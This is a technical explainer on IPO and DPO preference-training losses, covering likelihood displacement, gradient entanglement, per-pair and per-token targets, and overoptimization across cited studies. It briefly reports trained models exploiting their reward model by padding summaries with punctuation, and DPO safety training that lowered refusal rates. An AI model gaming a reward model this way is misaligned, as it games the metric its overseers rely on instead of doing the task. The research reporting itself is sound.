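The paper suggests giving each pair a margin that depends on the reference model's log-odds. But if the developer sets each margin so that the chosen response ends up more probable by the same factor on every pair, the reference model cancels out of the loss, which removes the restraint IPO was meant to provide. For long responses, it may not matter much if the rejected response stays more probable than the chosen one, because the model will almost never produce either text word for word. It matters more for short answers, such as "Yes" or "No", where both responses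 have a real chance of appearing.

### The margin fixes a ratio and no probability

Suppose the reference model gives both responses a probability of 0.01. One trained policy gives the chosen response 0.037 and the rejected one 0.001. Another gives them 0.000037 and 0.000001. Both policies have a margin of $\log 37$, or 3.61, so they have the same IPO loss at every $\tau$. But the chosen response is nearly four times as likely under the first policy as under the reference model. Under the second, it is 270 times less likely, and about 99.8 per cent of the pair's combined probability has moved to other responses.

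The second policy is a case of likelihood displacement, a term from Razin, Malladi and colleagues' *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call displacement benign when the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiments, Razin and colleagues trained a model on one prompt per run, with a single token as each response. The prompt stated an opinion, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over runs on ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and some of the lost probability went to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". They report similar findings with IPO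 in place of DPO.

The consequences can be serious in safety training. In another experiment, two models were trained with DPO on pairs of answers to unsafe prompts, with refusals labelled as better than compliance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the probability of both the rejected refusal and the preferred one, and answers that complied became more likely. A low probability for the rejected response was no benefit here, since that response was usually harmless.

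A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always a fault, however. The chosen response may only be the better of two poor answers, in which case a good policy should make both less likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give another reason to expect it. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so these responses resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples,

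$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \le 0,$$

so any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. In the paper's summarization runs, win rates at first improved while the chosen responses became less likely, and got worse only after a larger fall.

### Why the two probabilities move together

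Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace displacement to what they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. After one small step of gradient descent on a pair,

$$\Delta \log \pi(\text{chosen}) \approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big),$$

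$$\Delta \log \pi(\text{rejected}) \approx C\big(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big).$$

The number $C$ is the learning rate times the negative of the loss's slope. The change in each response's probability depends on the inner product $g_c \cdot g_r$, which is large when parameter changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. When $C$ is positive, there are three possible outcomes.

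| Inner product $g_c \cdot g_r$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Above $\|g_c\|^2$, below $\|g_r\|^2$ | falls | falls further |
| Above $\|g_r\|^2$, below $\|g_c\|^2$ | rises further | rises |

The margin grows in every row, so the loss falls. Yuan and colleagues find that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes it common for both log-probabilities to fall. But both can also rise, as in the last row. In a run on Reddit summaries, both rose overall with Mistral 7B and fell with Llama-3 8B. A rejected response can therefore end up more likely than it was before training, even though the loss has fallen.

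Shared wording makes the inner product large. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of short messages. The chosen response became more likely when the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when the same words followed both, and its probability fell further as the shared ending grew longer. Lowering the probability of the shared words after "Negative" also lowers it after "Positive", because the model represents the two contexts similarly.

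Different theoretical assumptions may explain why the good result for single words seems to conflict with the collapse of "No" in the experiments of Razin and colleagues, which also used single tokens. Yuan and colleagues prove that single-token pairs behave well, with a negative inner product, when training changes only the model's last layer and the model starts with equal probabilities on a handful of tokens. Razin and colleagues also let training change the internal representation of the prompt. In their analysis, the chosen token's probability falls faster the more its output vector (which the model uses to score that token) resembles the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" have much in common, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of their shared meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

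For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two responses. They trained on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen responses lost the most probability in the subsets with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect. The ranking by score also held with IPO. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

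### Does a finite target soften displacement?

IPO weights the two log-probabilities as DPO does, so the conditions in the table are the same for both methods. The methods differ in $C$, which is $2\eta(1/(2\tau) - h)$ for IPO, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $C$ shrinks to zero as $h$ reaches the target $1/(2\tau)$ and is negative beyond it. If the probabilities of both responses were falling as $h$ approached the target, a step taken once $h$ is past the target raises both, as long as the inner product is still in the same range.

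When training on a single pair with very small steps, IPO and DPO move the parameters in the same direction until IPO reaches its target margin. If they start from the same point, they follow the same path at different speeds, so IPO's policy at its target is identical to DPO's policy at the same margin. Any protection that IPO offers on that pair therefore comes from stopping at the target.

A smaller margin can still greatly reduce how far the chosen response's probability falls. Suppose $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The inner product is 1.6, so each step changes the chosen log-probability by $-0.6C$ and the rejected one by $-2.4C$, and the margin grows by $1.8C$. If the gradients stayed the same, a margin of 5 would make the chosen response about 5 times less likely, and a margin of 50 would make it about 17 million times less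 likely.

This protection is weaker on real datasets. Razin and colleagues show that training on other pairs can also lower a chosen response's probability, even when those pairs express different preferences. If these updates lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor, the pair's margin doesn't change, so IPO's loss on that pair doesn't correct the drop.

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries with nine losses, including IPO. With IPO, both the chosen and the rejected log-probabilities fell. However, their IPO code averaged log-probabilities over each response's tokens, so the target applied per token. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and both summaries have 30 tokens, a target of 5 per token is a margin of 150 for the whole response. The run confirms that a squared loss doesn't prevent displacement, but it gives little evidence of how much displacement the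 original loss causes at a modest target.

### Responses absent from the data

The floor and the closed form both assume that $\mu$ covers everything the reference model can produce, so they don't determine what happens to responses missing from the dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a counterexample in their appendix, in which the reference model is uniform over three responses and $\mu$ produces only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but the third can take any share of the total probability. Infinitely many policies therefore minimize the loss, and only one of them is the $\pi^*$ of the objective.

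Rafailov and colleagues state the problem for all losses of this type. They write the policy's log-ratios $\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ as a vector with one entry for every prompt and response. Each recorded pair is a row of a matrix $Q$, with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and zeros elsewhere. The loss depends only on $Q$ times the vector of log-ratios, so changing the log-ratios by any vector in the null space of $Q$, meaning any vector that $Q$ maps to zero, doesn't change the loss.

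Their proposition requires that the log-probabilities of recorded responses alone can be changed without changing any margin, and that every prompt has at least one response outside the data. If the loss has a minimum, it then has infinitely many minima that give probability to unseen responses. The proof lowers the log-probabilities of some recorded responses without changing any margin, then gives the freed probability to unseen ones.

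The paper describes the null-space requirement as the harder one to meet, and meets it with conflicting labels. Its example has three responses and two comparisons, and $y_1$ beats $y_2$ in one comparison and loses to it in the other. Any policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability minimizes the loss, whether each gets 0.5 or each gets almost nothing and $y_3$ gets the rest.

The null space exists whether or not the labels conflict, because subtracting the same number from the log-ratios of every recorded response to a prompt never changes a margin. DPO has a finite minimum only when the labels conflict. IPO has one in either case, so the proposition applies to it even with a single uncontested pair.

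#### A tree with one preference

Bad minima exist, but training may not find them. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether it does on a tree in which each sequence consists of a few choices among three branches, so that they could track the probability of every sequence. They first trained a small recurrent network on three example sequences, then used DPO, IPO or SLiC's hinge loss to train it on a single preference between two of them.

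All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, often concentrating it on a few of them. Under IPO, the sequences in the preference pair could lose much of their probability. Rafailov and colleagues describe similar trends at $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which correspond to IPO targets of 100, 10 and 2 because the target is $1/\beta$ in their notation. Even the smallest target did not prevent the shift. The curves were noisy, and the experiment deliberately made data extremely scarce by using only one preference. Still, it shows that the shift can occur in ordinary training from a sensible starting point.

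### The claim that IPO "does not exclude actions"

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that if a response never wins in the dataset, DPO drives its probability to zero at any regularization strength. They expect such responses to be common in small datasets, where most responses appear only once or twice. They report that in a small experiment, IPO instead lowered the probability gradually as $\tau$ changed.

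The printed dataset, which is the same in the preprint and the conference version, can't produce this result. It contains two comparisons, a over b and b over a, and none with c. With a softmax over three free numbers, the margin between a and b doesn't depend on c's number, so c receives no gradient. The two labels also cancel, so the uniform starting policy is already optimal under both DPO and IPO, and neither method would change it except through noise from uneven batches.

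A misprint is the most likely explanation. In the text, the pair of a and c is unobserved, which would fit a dataset where a is preferred to b and b to c. On that dataset c never wins, and DPO sends its probability to zero. IPO can meet both target margins exactly, which leaves c with a probability of 0.32 when $\tau$ is 10, 0.19 when $\tau$ is 1 and 0.00005 when $\tau$ is 0.1. The claim then holds for a response that appears in the data and always loses, although its probability is close to zero when $\tau$ is 0.1.

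The probability of a response that is missing from the data depends on how the model shares its parameters. Suppose the model has the same three free numbers, starts from a uniform distribution, and trains on a single comparison in which a beats b. Gradient descent raises a's number and lowers b's by the same amount, leaving c's unchanged. At a margin of 5, the probabilities are 0.918 for a, 0.006 for b and 0.075 for c. Under DPO the margin keeps growing and c's probability goes to zero, although no rater judged c. IPO's target is finite, so in this case c keeps some probability. In the tree, where the sequences shared a network's parameters, IPO raised the probability of some unseen sequences.

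## One target for every pair: severity, quality gaps and length

Suppose a dataset contains one pair in which a refusal beats working instructions for a nerve agent, and another in which "Happy to help" beats "Glad to help". If each pair has a single label, IPO gives both the same target margin, which is 5 when $\tau$ is 0.1. The label records only which response won, so the loss doesn't depend on how much the result matters.

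DPO doesn't treat the two pairs differently either, since its best margin is infinite for both. But a developer who uses IPO has to pick one finite target margin, and it's hard to find one that suits both pairs.

### Severity

Setting $\tau$ to 0.036, as in the earlier one-in-a-million example, might suit the nerve-agent instructions, but it suppresses "Glad to help" just as much. It also raises the target from 5 to 13.8, so a mislabelled pair, taken alone, ends up with a margin of 13.8 in the wrong direction. The limit on the best policy's KL divergence, $1/\tau$, rises from 10 to about 28.

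Having many people judge each pair restores some of the difference if they agree more on some pairs than on others. If 55 per cent prefer "Happy to help" in one pair and everyone prefers the refusal in the other, IPO's best margins are 0.5 and 5. This requires separate judgments of the same pair, which most datasets lack. Copying one record ten times gives the pair more weight against other pairs that share the model's parameters, but its target is still 5.

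Agreement between raters also doesn't measure how serious an error is. Nearly everyone prefers a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a typo, so the best margin for that pair is close to 5 as well. Two answers about a drug dose might differ only in one dangerous error. If 30 per cent of raters notice the error and the rest split evenly, the safe answer wins 65 per cent of the time and its best margin is 1.5. IPO would then train the model towards a larger margin for the typo than for the dangerous error.

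The squared loss itself could account for severity if a developer gave each pair a weight $s$ and set its target at $s/(2\tau)$. The earlier argument for using recorded labels still works if a win adds $s/2$ to a response's score and a loss subtracts $s/2$, because the pair's two contributions cancel. The best policy then gives each response the reference model's probability times $e^{\text{average score}/\tau}$, normalized as before. With $\tau$ at 0.1, a weight of 2.76 on the nerve-agent pair gives it a target of 13.8, while ordinary pairs, with a weight of 1, stay at 5. But someone has to supply the weights, and the limits on the margins and the KL divergence grow with the largest weight.

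### Small and large gaps in quality

A uniform target also doesn't account for ordinary differences in quality. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's best policy makes $\beta h$ equal to the true difference in reward between two responses, while IPO's target makes $\tau h$ equal to 1/2 on every pair. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, concludes that IPO amplifies the signal when the true difference is below 1/2 and dampens it when the difference is above 1/2.

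A gap of 1/2 means that about 62 per cent of raters prefer the better response. If 55 per cent prefer it, the gap is 0.2, and IPO's target of 1/2 is two and a half times the gap. If 99 per cent prefer it, the gap is 4.6, and the target is only about a ninth of the gap.

However, this comparison mixes two situations, because the DPO figure is the optimum over many labels, while the IPO figure assumes one label per pair. The next table separates them for a prompt with two responses. Each entry is the best margin multiplied by the regularization strength.

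| True reward gap | Raters preferring the better response | DPO, many labels | IPO, many labels | DPO, one correct label | IPO, one correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.2 | 0.05 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 0.38 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 | infinite | 0.5 |

With many labels, IPO does not amplify quality gaps. Its best margin is at most a quarter of DPO's at the same regularization strength, and the shortfall is greatest for large gaps. If the developer sets $\tau$ to $\beta/4$, the conversion that Tang and colleagues recommend for small margins, the two methods have about the same best margin for small gaps, and IPO's is noticeably smaller only for large ones.

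Rho's amplification therefore occurs when a pair has one label and the model fits it in isolation. Most datasets have one label per pair, but a network that sees many similar pairs with conflicting labels will partly average the labels. Real training probably falls between the two halves of the table.

### Prompts the reference model already handles well

A single regularization strength also applies both to prompts where the reference model is already good and to prompts where it is bad, which forces a trade-off. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) define the ideal policy as one whose probabilities reflect the raters' preferences in proportion. They prove that if the reference model matches this ideal on some prompts and is far from it on others, then, under mild assumptions about the labels, any training that moves the policy closer to the ideal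 where the reference model is bad also moves it away from the ideal where the reference model is good.

The theorem covers IPO, DPO and every other loss that applies one fixed function, with at most one dip, to the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' probability ratios.

Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each, and 80 per cent of raters prefer the first response on both, so its ideal probability is 0.8. The reference model gives that response a probability of 0.8 on the good prompt and 0.2 on the bad one. IPO's best margin is the same for both prompts because it depends on the raters' preferences and $\tau$ but not on the reference model.

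| $\tau$ | Best margin | Good prompt, starting at 0.8 | Bad prompt, starting at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.805 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.844 | 0.252 |
| 0.108 | 2.77 | 0.985 | 0.8 |

The setting that repairs the bad prompt multiplies the odds by 16 on the good prompt too. DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives exactly the same result as the last row, so IPO's finite target makes no difference here.

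How much this matters depends on whether one accepts the ideal. A developer who wants variety in proportion to people's tastes will see the move from 0.8 to 0.985 as damage, while one who wants the response that most raters prefer will see it as an improvement. The move is also an improvement under the RLHF objective, which favours higher reward. Hu and colleagues propose a loss called TYPO, designed to preserve the model's behaviour on good prompts while improving it on bad ones. Varying the margin with the size of the quality gap would not achieve this by itself, because the gap is the same on both prompts in the example.

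### Four ways to treat pairs differently

Several methods vary the training signal with the quality gap. All four described here keep a form of the logistic loss, so whether they have a finite optimum depends on how the gap enters the loss.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (ODPO), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) replace the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ with $-\log\sigma(\beta h - \Delta)$, where the offset $\Delta$ grows with the difference between the two responses' scores. Part of their motivation is harmful or toxic content, where raters have strong preferences. In their summarization experiment, people had scored summaries out of 7, and the offset was the logarithm of the difference in scores. A one-point difference gives an offset of 0, which is plain DPO, and a six-point difference gives 1.79. A larger offset keeps the loss steep up to a larger $h$, but if a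 pair has only one label, the loss still keeps falling as $h$ grows.

ODPO's clearest gain was in reducing toxicity, when Amini and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on pairs scored by a toxicity classifier. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to ODPO. On summarization, ODPO beat DPO in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62 per cent result is clearly different from an even split. Even the toxicity scores are an imperfect guide to severity, because they measure the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic rather than the harm the text could do.

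Margin matching preference optimization (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the label, converting the difference between two ratings into a target probability below 1. In the paper's example, responses rated 10 and 1 get a target of 0.95, and responses rated 10 and 7 get 0.7. The DPO loss then behaves as if raters had split in those proportions. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is lowest at margins of 29 and 8.5. Like IPO, MMPO has a finite optimal margin for each pair, but in MMPO it depends on the rating gap.

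Kim and colleagues tested MMPO on Gemma 7B with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores conversations out of 10. The model started at 6.84. Training on votes from Reddit users lowered the score to 6.49 with DPO and raised it to 7.23 with MMPO. Training on GPT-4's ratings instead raised it to 7.40 with DPO and 7.53 with MMPO, but lowered it to 6.50 with IPO.

γ-PO needs no ratings. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, subtract a margin inside the logistic loss, as ODPO does, but compute it from the policy's own implicit rewards during training. Pairs on which the policy already sees a large gap get a larger margin, and ambiguous pairs get a smaller one. A penalty keeps the margins from becoming too unequal. Their main experiments add this to SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities per token. On AlpacaEval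 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, the win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 34.1 to 39.0 per cent after a correction for length, and from 33.3 to 34.3 per cent without it.

Rho's own method, margin-adaptive DPO (MADPO), first trains a reward model and uses its estimated gap $g$ to weight each pair's DPO loss. For most pairs the weight is $\sigma(cg)/\sigma(g)$, where the coefficient $c$ is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. When $c$ is 4, the weight is 1.34 if the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by 1, and 0.07 if it puts the rejected response ahead by 1. The amplification therefore works largely by discounting labels that contradict the reward model.

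If the labels follow the reward model's probabilities, the optimum for such a pair is $\beta h = cg$, or 4 instead of 1. Rho states this formula for every pair, but the proof covers only pairs with gaps below a chosen threshold. Above it, MADPO no longer reweights labels that contradict the reward model, and the loss has its optimum at

$$\beta h = \log\frac{\sigma(cg)}{\sigma(-g)}.$$

This margin is never more than log 2, or 0.69, below the true gap. For a gap of 10, even a $c$ of zero gives 9.3, so easy pairs are dampened only slightly. With a single label, the weight only rescales DPO's slope, and the best margin is still infinite.

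Rho's ablation fits this reading. In a summarization test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an AI judge compared each trained model with the untrained one. The net win rate (wins minus losses) was 42 to 45 per cent for DPO, 48 to 52 per cent for MADPO with only the dampening, and 80 to 83 per cent for MADPO with only the amplification. In direct comparisons, full MADPO beat IPO by 65 to 68 points and DPO by 31 to 35. Rho attributes IPO's result to its rigid target, but the experiment both changes the loss and adds a reward model. It also covers only one model and one task.

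| Method | What varies between pairs | Finite optimum with one label per pair | What it needs that IPO does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO | Offset inside the loss | No | Scores or graded preferences |
| MMPO | Target probability | Yes | Ratings of both responses |
| γ-PO | Margin inside the loss | No | Margins recomputed during training |
| MADPO | Weight on the loss | No | A trained reward model |

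MADPO and γ-PO treat small gaps in opposite ways, because Rho regards them as the most informative and Sun and colleagues regard them as the most likely to be noise. Both methods can show gains partly because they measure the gap differently. MADPO has an outside estimate of which response is better and can discount a doubtful label, whereas γ-PO has only the policy's current estimate, so it makes more sense for γ-PO to treat small gaps cautiously.

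The reward distillation method of Fisch and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest to IPO's squared loss with a separate target for each pair. Like MADPO, it needs a reward model. These methods account for severity only if the scores measure it.

### A target for the response or for each token

IPO's derivation uses the probability of the whole response, so a target of 5 applies to the whole response, regardless of its length. For a 100-token answer, that averages to a change of only 0.05 per token.

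The change need not be spread evenly across the answer's tokens. A policy can reach a margin of 5 by making the first token of a harmful answer 148 times less likely. If something else in the prompt leads the model to produce that token, the remaining tokens can be as likely as they were before training.

Some implementations, like the one Yuan and colleagues used, apply the target per token instead. For two 100-token responses, a target of 5 then means a total margin of 500, which may be impossible to reach in practice. Suppose the reference model gives each token of the chosen response a probability of about one half, or a log-probability of about −0.7. Even a policy that gives each of these tokens a probability of 1 gains only 0.7 per token. The other 4.3 per token has to come from the rejected response, whose total log-probability must fall by 430. For most of such a run, the margin is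 so far below the target that the slope of IPO's loss has barely decreased.

Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, a paper from the company Cohere, give averaging a theoretical basis. They replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, solve the RLHF objective in that form, and convert the solution back. The reward then satisfies

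$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $Z$ depends only on the prompt. The last term cancels between two responses, as in DPO, which leaves the usual loss with averaged log-probabilities. Rearranging the formula shows the price. For the same reward, a 100-token response's log-probability moves ten times as far from the reference model's as a 10-token response's. Averaging evens out the change per token and loosens the hold on long responses as a whole.

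One experiment compared both versions of DPO and IPO by training Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts. A reward model relabelled the pairs and scored the results. The best regularization strengths were as follows:

| Method | Best value, summed | Best value, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 |
| IPO | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The paper describes the $\tau$ values for the averaged version as ten times the originals, but the listed values differ by a factor of 30, which is about what the summary lengths would predict. A $\tau$ of 0.01 gives a target of 50 for the whole summary, while 0.3 gives 1.67 per token, or 50 for a 30-token summary and 67 for a 40-token one. The two versions of IPO did best at roughly the same total margin, ten times the target of 5 that a $\tau$ of 0.1 would set with summed log-probabilities.

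With averaging, the reward rose more slowly, was higher than without it for a time, and then settled at a similar level. For most of training, the averaged versions earned a higher reward at a given length. Near the end of the two passes through the data, all the models began to exploit the reward model, and the averaged ones did so more, producing summaries that ended in long runs of punctuation. The evidence that averaging gives a better balance between length and quality therefore comes from the first one and a half passes. It also relies on the same reward model that supplied the labels.

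### What Hugging Face's library does

Many published IPO results depend on this choice because they use Hugging Face's TRL library. TRL first offered the IPO loss in version 0.7.5, and pull request 1265 later introduced averaging for IPO. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite that pull request in a June 2024 paper, so TRL was averaging by then.

According to the September 2025 version of the library's documentation page, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the IPO loss averages the response's log-likelihoods "as per the paper", whereas DPO's sums them. But Grinsztajn and colleagues, including Gheshlaghi Azar, the IPO paper's first author, write that the paper did not discuss averaging. Its experiments treated each response as a single action, so summing and averaging would have given the same result. The paper's formulas correspond to a sum.

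By August 2026, when version 1.10.0 was current, Hugging Face had removed the sentence about averaging from the IPO entry, but this doesn't show that the code has gone back to summing. The newer page defines the library's `beta` setting for IPO as $\tau$, with a default of 0.1. That default sets a target of 5 for the whole response if the code sums, or 5 per token if it averages.

The ambiguity also affects comparisons between methods, including some of IPO's benchmark scores. Rho tuned IPO over regularization strengths of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. If the code summed log-probabilities, that range includes the best value Grinsztajn and colleagues found for summing on the same kind of summaries. If it averaged them, the range misses their best value for averaging, 0.3, and the smallest setting sets a target margin of 50 per token.

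## What happens when training runs long

On a pair with a single label, DPO widens the margin for as long as training lasts, while IPO stops at its target, so the difference should matter most in long runs. Long runs risk overoptimization, a fall in the model's true quality when training continues past its best point. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes IPO as resolving this problem, but its argument is based on the form of the two objectives, and experimental results are more mixed.

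Four controlled studies compare IPO with DPO. Agarwal et al. (2025) and Rafailov et al., in their 2024 paper on overoptimization, found IPO more stable. Tang et al. (2024) found that both losses reach about the same quality at the same KL divergence. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land et al., 2024) found that quality can also decline under IPO. All four studies used a separate judge to score the policy at intervals during training, because the training loss can keep falling while quality gets worse.

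### A collapse that the squared loss avoided

Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using human preference labels from the TL;DR dataset. They compared the logistic loss with the squared loss in the form $(\beta h - 1)^2$, which has a target of $1/\beta$, and tried $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with each. The runs lasted 20,000 steps, with 32 pairs per step. At regular intervals, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the policy's summaries with the reference model's.

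Quality rose at a similar rate under both losses and peaked after about 2,000 steps. It then collapsed under the logistic loss but stayed near its peak under the squared loss for the rest of the run. The published curves use a $\beta$ of 0.1 for the logistic loss, which did best at that value, and 0.5 for the squared loss, which showed no significant difference across the three values of $\beta$ tested.

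Training with either loss lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses. The fall was mild under the squared loss and steep under the logistic loss, especially for the rejected responses. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this steep fall caused the collapse. In the last batch, the margin averaged 73.2 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss.

A margin of 4.7 is small next to 73, but it is more than twice the nominal target of 2 that a $\beta$ of 0.5 implies. At that $\beta$, an average margin of 4.68 means an average loss of at least $(0.5 \times 4.68 - 1)^2$, or 1.8, which is higher than the untrained policy's loss of 1. Disagreement between raters can't explain the excess, since it pulls margins below the target. The table of margins may use a different $\beta$ from the quality curves. It doesn't give its $\beta$ values, but the curvature it lists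 for the logistic loss fits 0.1. At a $\beta$ of 0.1 the target is 10, and IPO's formula for a split vote gives a margin of 4.7 when 73 per cent of raters agree. With either $\beta$, the squared loss kept margins far smaller than 73.

Another comparison helps to locate the source of the stability. Agarwal and colleagues repeated both runs with the reference model left out of the loss, so that the squared loss aimed for a fixed ratio between the policy's own two probabilities. The logistic loss collapsed again. The squared loss stayed stable, though its quality was consistently a little lower than with the reference model. This suggests that the finite target did more for stability than the comparison with the reference model did. (All the runs also included a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005, which did not save the logistic loss.)

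Several features of the experiment made a collapse more likely. The learning rate was 0.0001, at least three times what Tang and colleagues used on a similar model, and it reached that level at step 2,000, just as quality peaked. Each run processed 640,000 pairs. If the dataset was the 92,000-pair version that Rafailov and colleagues used, that is about seven passes, and quality peaked during the first. The judge's instructions also called for "very short and high quality summaries", so part of the drop in score may reflect length if the summaries grew longer during training.

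### Quality that rises and then falls

Overoptimization also appears in much shorter runs. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. Each run made a single pass through the data, about 720 steps of 128 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policy's summaries with the dataset's own on 256 held-out prompts.

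For every loss function, the win rate first rose as the KL divergence grew, then fell. Runs with weak regularization usually did best after training on a quarter of the data and got worse from there. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and began to get worse almost at once.

IPO did better than the other two losses in two respects. It ended with a lower KL divergence at the same $\beta$, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate showed little or no decline. With 256 prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a small decline.

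Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the formula is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. It rises at first and peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more firmly than they support this particular curve.

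Within a given model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate, so a developer would have trouble using these training statistics to find the peak. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with a length penalty still got worse at high KL divergence.

#### IPO with large margins

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, where IPO also declined. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere. One dataset was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 pairs built from GPT-4's ratings, and the other was a proprietary set of more than 100,000 pairs. They tried six settings each for DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, training for at most one pass through the data. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those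 of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DPO and IPO, they summed log-probabilities over tokens, so IPO's target applied to the whole response.

The best checkpoints gave intermediate probabilities to both the chosen and rejected responses. The runs with the widest gaps between the two responses' log-probabilities did not win most often, and under both DPO and IPO, very wide gaps could lower the win probability after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through UltraFeedback. Across all the methods, a curve fitted the relationship between the chosen response's log-probability and the win probability about 25 per cent more closely than a straight line did. The chosen response's log-probability did not correlate significantly with answer length.

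Quality can still decline this way under IPO, because the finite target may lie beyond the margin at which quality is highest. If quality peaked at a margin of 20 and the target were 50, the policy would pass its best point and get worse before it stopped. A target of 10 would stop it before the peak. IPO therefore prevents this kind of overoptimization only if the developer chooses a suitable $\tau$.

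#### A warning sign in the next-token probabilities

Shi and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble that developers could monitor without a judge. They measured the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the probabilities are nearly equal and low when one token has most of the probability.

A two-token example shows why entropy can rise and then fall. Suppose the chosen response's token starts with a probability of 0.9 and an alternative with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. If training lowers the chosen token's probability to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit. If training lowers it further to 0.1, the entropy returns to 0.47 bits, but the alternative now has a probability of 0.9. The chosen token's probability falls throughout, but the alternative becomes the more likely token only in the second half of the fall.

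Under DPO and IPO, entropy and the win probability often began to fall at the same point in training. In a set of IPO runs where entropy did not fall, the win probability did not decline much. Falling entropy is a less useful sign of this decline under the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising and the ten most likely tokens lost probability to less likely ones.

The best stopping point also depends on what the developer wants. Models that kept a higher probability for the chosen responses scored better on two sets of factual questions, even when their open-ended answers won less often. Part of that difference comes from scoring by word overlap, which gave the one-word answer "Senegal" 100 per cent and a correct full sentence 8.7 per cent. But the trend remained when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct.

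### The same quality at the same KL divergence

In a set-up close to that of Agarwal and colleagues, Tang and colleagues trained a T5 model for 20,000 steps to summarize Reddit posts. They report the model's size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another. They removed the mismatch between the labels and the judge by using the same 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel the training pairs and later judge the results.

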